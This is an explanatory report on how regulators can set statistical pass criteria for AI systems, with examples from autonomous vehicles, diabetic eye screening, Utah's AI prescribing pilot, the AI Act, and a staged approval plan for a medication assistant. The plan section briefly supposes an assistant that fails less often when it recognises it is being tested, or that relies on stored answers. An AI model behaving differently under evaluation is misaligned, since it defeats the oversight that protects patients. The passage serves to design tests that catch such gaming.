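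Testing each part of a failure separately can require much less driving. Suppose a vehicle kills someone only if its cameras and its radar both miss a pedestrian in the same hour. If each misses one in about 3,160 hours and the misses are independent, both will miss together about once in ten million hours. Testers could confirm each sensor's rate with about 9,500 hours of driving without a miss. But if even one camera miss in 100 coincides with a radar miss, perhaps because of heavy rain, the death rate is about 32 times the suggested limit.

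Ciuffo and colleagues accept this method only if the system's design shows that the faults are independent to some degree. Testing alone can hardly prove this independence, as with programs written by separate teams. The researchers also recommend combining any numerical result with qualitative arguments.

#### Who chooses the limit

The figure of one death per ten million hours is not binding. The manufacturer defines the acceptance criteria and may use any metric, even a qualitative one, if it can show that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk. The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC) objected to this when the rule was in draft and argued that authorities should set the acceptable level of safety.

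Levy and Perl's argument against letting developers set their own limits supports ETSC's position, although the approval authority can still question the manufacturer's choice. Ciuffo and colleagues say the manufacturer must justify how it derived the limit from accident data. They add that the manufacturer could choose a stricter limit because crash statistics include careless drivers, but their guidance is voluntary.

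#### Reports after approval

After approval, the manufacturer must immediately report any collision that injures someone badly enough to need medical attention. It has a month to report problems that need a remedy. Each year it must show that the vehicles' performance is consistent with the assessment made before approval.

The annual comparison will provide little information about deaths at first. A hundred vehicles, each driven ten hours a day, drive 365,000 hours a year. If nobody died in that time, the 95% upper bound on the death rate would be about eight per million hours, 82 times the suggested limit.

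### Safety cases in the 2026 United Nations framework

On 24 June 2026, a United Nations forum approved Regulation No. 185, which covers systems that do all the driving (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). A parallel Global Technical Regulation serves countries with other certification systems. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* said the regulation was expected to take effect in about a month, but the official United Nations notification (2026), dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object. The regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them do.

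The manufacturer must show, mainly through a safety case, that its system drives at least as safely as a competent human. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes a safety case as a structured set of claims, arguments and evidence. Authorities can then ask for demonstrations, audits or further tests. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a co-chair of the drafting group said in March 2026 that the drafts rely more on the safety case, the manufacturer's safety management and monitoring of systems in use than on strict pass/fail criteria.

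This approach leaves much of the statistics to the manufacturer. In spring 2026, the European Commission proposed removing references to sample-size methods from the official guidance on testing how a system falls back to a safe state, and asking manufacturers to explain their choice of scenarios instead (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). It also proposed encouraging manufacturers to show how they calculated the number of people in their tests. The guidance creates no new obligations, so a manufacturer could follow it without committing to a particular confidence level.

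#### What happens after a collision in testing

SAE, an engineering standards body, proposed that if a vehicle collides during testing, the manufacturer must find the cause. If the driving system contributed, the manufacturer must show before approval how it has dealt with the cause. A failed test would then lead to an investigation instead of being tolerated or leading directly to refusal.

This makes a narrow patch harder to defend, but an explanation does not measure the failure rate of the repaired system. If a vehicle has one collision in 100,000 km and its manufacturer convincingly repairs the cause, the assessor still has to decide how far the new version should drive without another collision. Littlewood and Wright's stopping rules, or a test that starts again with a smaller share of the error allowance, would supply that distance.

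Some systems may also be hard to explain. In October 2026, Japan raised concerns about vehicles in which a single AI model does everything from reading the sensors to choosing the action. These concerns included the difficulty of reproducing a failure and finding its cause (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). For such a vehicle, the approval authority may need more evidence from random samples because it can rely less on the manufacturer's explanation.

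#### Counting near misses

Regulators can learn about a new fleet sooner by counting events that are more common than crashes. A paper the Commission submitted in October 2026 used driving records with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. One measure, based on the distance to the vehicle ahead, would rank a randomly chosen crash as more dangerous than a randomly chosen stretch of normal driving about 88% of the time.

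A limit on near misses could give an early warning, but it is useful only if someone knows how near misses relate to deaths. A cautious system might have few crashes of its own but often brake so sharply that other vehicles nearly hit it.

### An eye-screening system with limits on two kinds of error

IDx-DR examines photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease and gives a result without a specialist. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system for detection of diabetic retinopathy in primary care offices* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) reports a test of the system on 900 people with diabetes. Before the test, the researchers set minimums of 85% for sensitivity (the share of people with the disease that the system detects) and 82.5% for specificity (the share of people without it that the system correctly clears).

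| Measure | Minimum | Result | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 85% | 87.2% | 81.8% to 91.2% |
| Specificity | 82.5% | 90.7% | 88.3% to 92.7% |

The whole interval for specificity is above the minimum. The estimate for sensitivity is also above its minimum, but the lower end of its interval is not, so the system would have failed a rule that required the lower end to exceed 85%. To pass, it would have needed to detect roughly 90% of the about 200 people in the trial who had the disease.

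The US Food and Drug Administration authorised IDx-DR in 2018. The system misses about one case in eight, so a zero-failure rule would have ruled it out, even though many people with diabetes never see an eye specialist. Because the trial set limits for both sensitivity and specificity, a system could not pass by referring everyone to a specialist, which would detect every case but give a specificity of zero.

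The trial also measured the share of patients for whom the system could give a result, which was 96.1%. The medication assistant needs a similar measure, so that it cannot pass by sending every patient to a pharmacist.

### Supervised prescribing in Utah

Utah lets companies try AI systems on patients under agreements that relax a state rule for one product. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes these agreements as limited and supervised. Their staged supervision resembles an approval scheme, but they are not certificates, and the Utah Department of Commerce says an agreement is not an endorsement or approval of the company's technology.

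The state's 12-month agreement with Doctronic lets an AI system renew prescriptions for chronic conditions such as diabetes and high blood pressure. According to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, physicians check the first 250 renewals in each drug class. The system then prescribes on its own, and about 10% of its renewals go into a random sample for review.

If physicians found no errors in 250 renewals, the 95% upper bound on the error rate for that class would be 1.2%, provided the first patients resembled later ones. Once the system prescribes on its own, physicians should expect about nine errors outside the sample for every one they find in it.

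Doctronic says its system matches physicians' treatment plans 99% of the time (Deseret News, 2026). If every mismatch were an error and renewals had the same error rate, the system would have only an 8% chance of completing 250 renewals without an error, so what happens after an error would matter a great deal. If physicians restarted the count from zero after each error, the system would need about 1,130 renewals on average to complete 250 in a row without one, even if it had not improved.

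A scheme could also relax supervision in stages. Suppose an AI system issued new prescriptions for acne creams. A physician might approve every prescription for the first 100 patients, review prescriptions after they were issued for the next 400, and then check only a weekly sample.

No errors in the first 100 patients would put the upper bound on the error rate at 3.0%, and none in 500 would lower it to 0.6%. A system that made an error for one patient in 50 would still have a 13% chance of making none in the first 100. It would then make about eight errors among the next 400 patients. Physicians would find these only after prescribing, which may be tolerable for acne creams but would not be for warfarin.

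Requiring a set number of reviews is an acceptance criterion only if someone decides in advance how many errors will halt the rollout. Publishing that limit also helps when experts disagree about whether to continue, because both sides can compare the review results with it. In one such disagreement, Utah's medical licensing board sent a letter on 20 April 2026 urging the state to suspend the Doctronic pilot (Hooper Lundy, *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program*). Eleven of the board's 14 members signed it (Utah Department of Commerce, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns*, 2026).

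### Thresholds set in advance under the AI Act

Article 9(8) of the AI Act requires thresholds that are set before testing and suit the system's purpose. Setting them in advance prevents developers from fitting the threshold to the result. Suppose an assistant gives harmful answers to 12 of 1,000 random questions, which puts the upper bound on its rate of harmful answers at 1.9%. A developer who could choose the threshold afterwards would be tempted to set it at 2%.

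A developer who expects that result can also set the limit at 2% beforehand. The article does not specify whether the threshold applies to the observed failure rate or to its upper bound, or whether the test cases must come from a random sample. A company could therefore set a pass mark of 95% on a fixed list and call it a probabilistic threshold. Without a standard that supplies numbers, much depends on how willing authorities are to challenge the developer's choice.

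### A combined plan for the medication assistant

The medication regulator could use all of these elements and publish every number in advance. The plan below keeps the 1% limit on harmful answers and allows the company three attempts at approval.

| Stage | Evidence | Condition for moving on |
|---|---|---|
| Must-pass list | 40 known deadly dangers, each in five new wordings | No failures in 200 runs |
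| Fresh random sample | 1,082 questions from pharmacies | At most four harmful answers, none of them deadly, and at most 91 referrals to a pharmacist |
| Supervised use | 913 answers in 20 pharmacies, which pharmacists check before patients see them | At most four harmful answers, none of them deadly |
| Limited release | 20,000 questions a month, with 1,000 answers chosen at random for scoring | Three months in a row with at most six harmful answers in each |

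The list protects patients from dangers the regulator already knows about. If the assistant fails one run in 10,000, it has a 98% chance of passing all 200. The regulator writes new wordings for each attempt and keeps them secret until the test, so stored answers are less likely to help.

The random sample has 1,082 questions because the regulator divides the 5% error allowance equally among the three attempts. An assistant that fails 1% of the time has at most a 1.7% chance of passing this stage on each attempt, while one that fails 0.2% of the time has a 93% chance. If the assistant refers no more than 91 questions to a pharmacist, the regulator can conclude with 95% confidence that it refers fewer than 10% of questions.

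If the assistant passes despite giving a few harmful answers, the regulator knows about faults that are still in it. The company can add a filter that replaces those answers with advice to ask a pharmacist. The test results still apply if the filter does nothing else, but any broader repair requires a new test.

Supervised use checks whether the assistant behaves the same way outside the test. An assistant that fails on 0.2% of questions when it recognises a test and 1% otherwise will probably pass the random sample, but it has only a 5% chance of passing supervised use. An assistant that fails on 0.2% of questions everywhere has an 88% chance of passing the first three stages on one attempt. Scoring those three stages takes the pharmacists about 366 hours.

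#### When to stop the release

During the limited release, the regulator suspends the assistant as soon as scorers find a seventh harmful answer in one month. An assistant with a 0.2% failure rate has about a 5% chance of a needless suspension in a year. If its failure rate rises to 1%, it has an 87% chance of suspension in each full month.

Since pharmacists score one answer in 20, the assistant will have given about 140 harmful answers by the time they find seven, whether it fails on 1% of questions or 5%. At the higher rate, it reaches that number sooner.

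Wider use makes the same rule much less protective. If patients asked 50 million questions a year and pharmacists still scored only 1,000 answers a month, the assistant would give about 29,000 harmful answers before they found the seventh one. To keep that number at 140, pharmacists would have to spend about 35,000 hours a month scoring answers. A precaution that takes less work is to release every update only in the original 20 pharmacies for at least the first month.

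A separate rule covers deadly answers. If the sample or a patient's report reveals one, the assistant immediately stops answering questions about that drug until the company has explained and fixed the cause.

#### Weaknesses of the plan

The pharmacists who score the answers may miss failures. If they overlooked one in five harmful answers planted to test them, the random sample would need about 1,350 questions to give the same protection. They may overlook more when they see the assistant's answer before forming their own opinion, so some of them should answer the question themselves first.

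The 20 pharmacies may also be unrepresentative. If they all serve cities, the assistant could pass every stage and still fail with patients in remote areas, who may ask different questions because they cannot easily see a doctor. The regulator should choose the pharmacies at random from several types of area. Even then, patients from one pharmacy may ask similar questions, which would reduce the effective sample size.

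Under the plan, the regulator also cannot confirm before wide release that at most one answer in a million is deadly. At 1,000 scored answers a month, reaching the required three million would take 250 years. Patients' reports cover far more questions but miss some failures. If half of all deadly answers led to a report, the regulator would need six million questions with no report of a deadly answer. That would take 25 years in the limited release and about six weeks in national use.

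The regulator would therefore have to expose millions of patients to the assistant before learning whether it met that limit. An assistant exactly at the limit would give those patients about six deadly answers. The company can reduce this risk beforehand by answering every question about high-risk drugs with stored answers that pharmacists have checked, and using the language model only for the rest.
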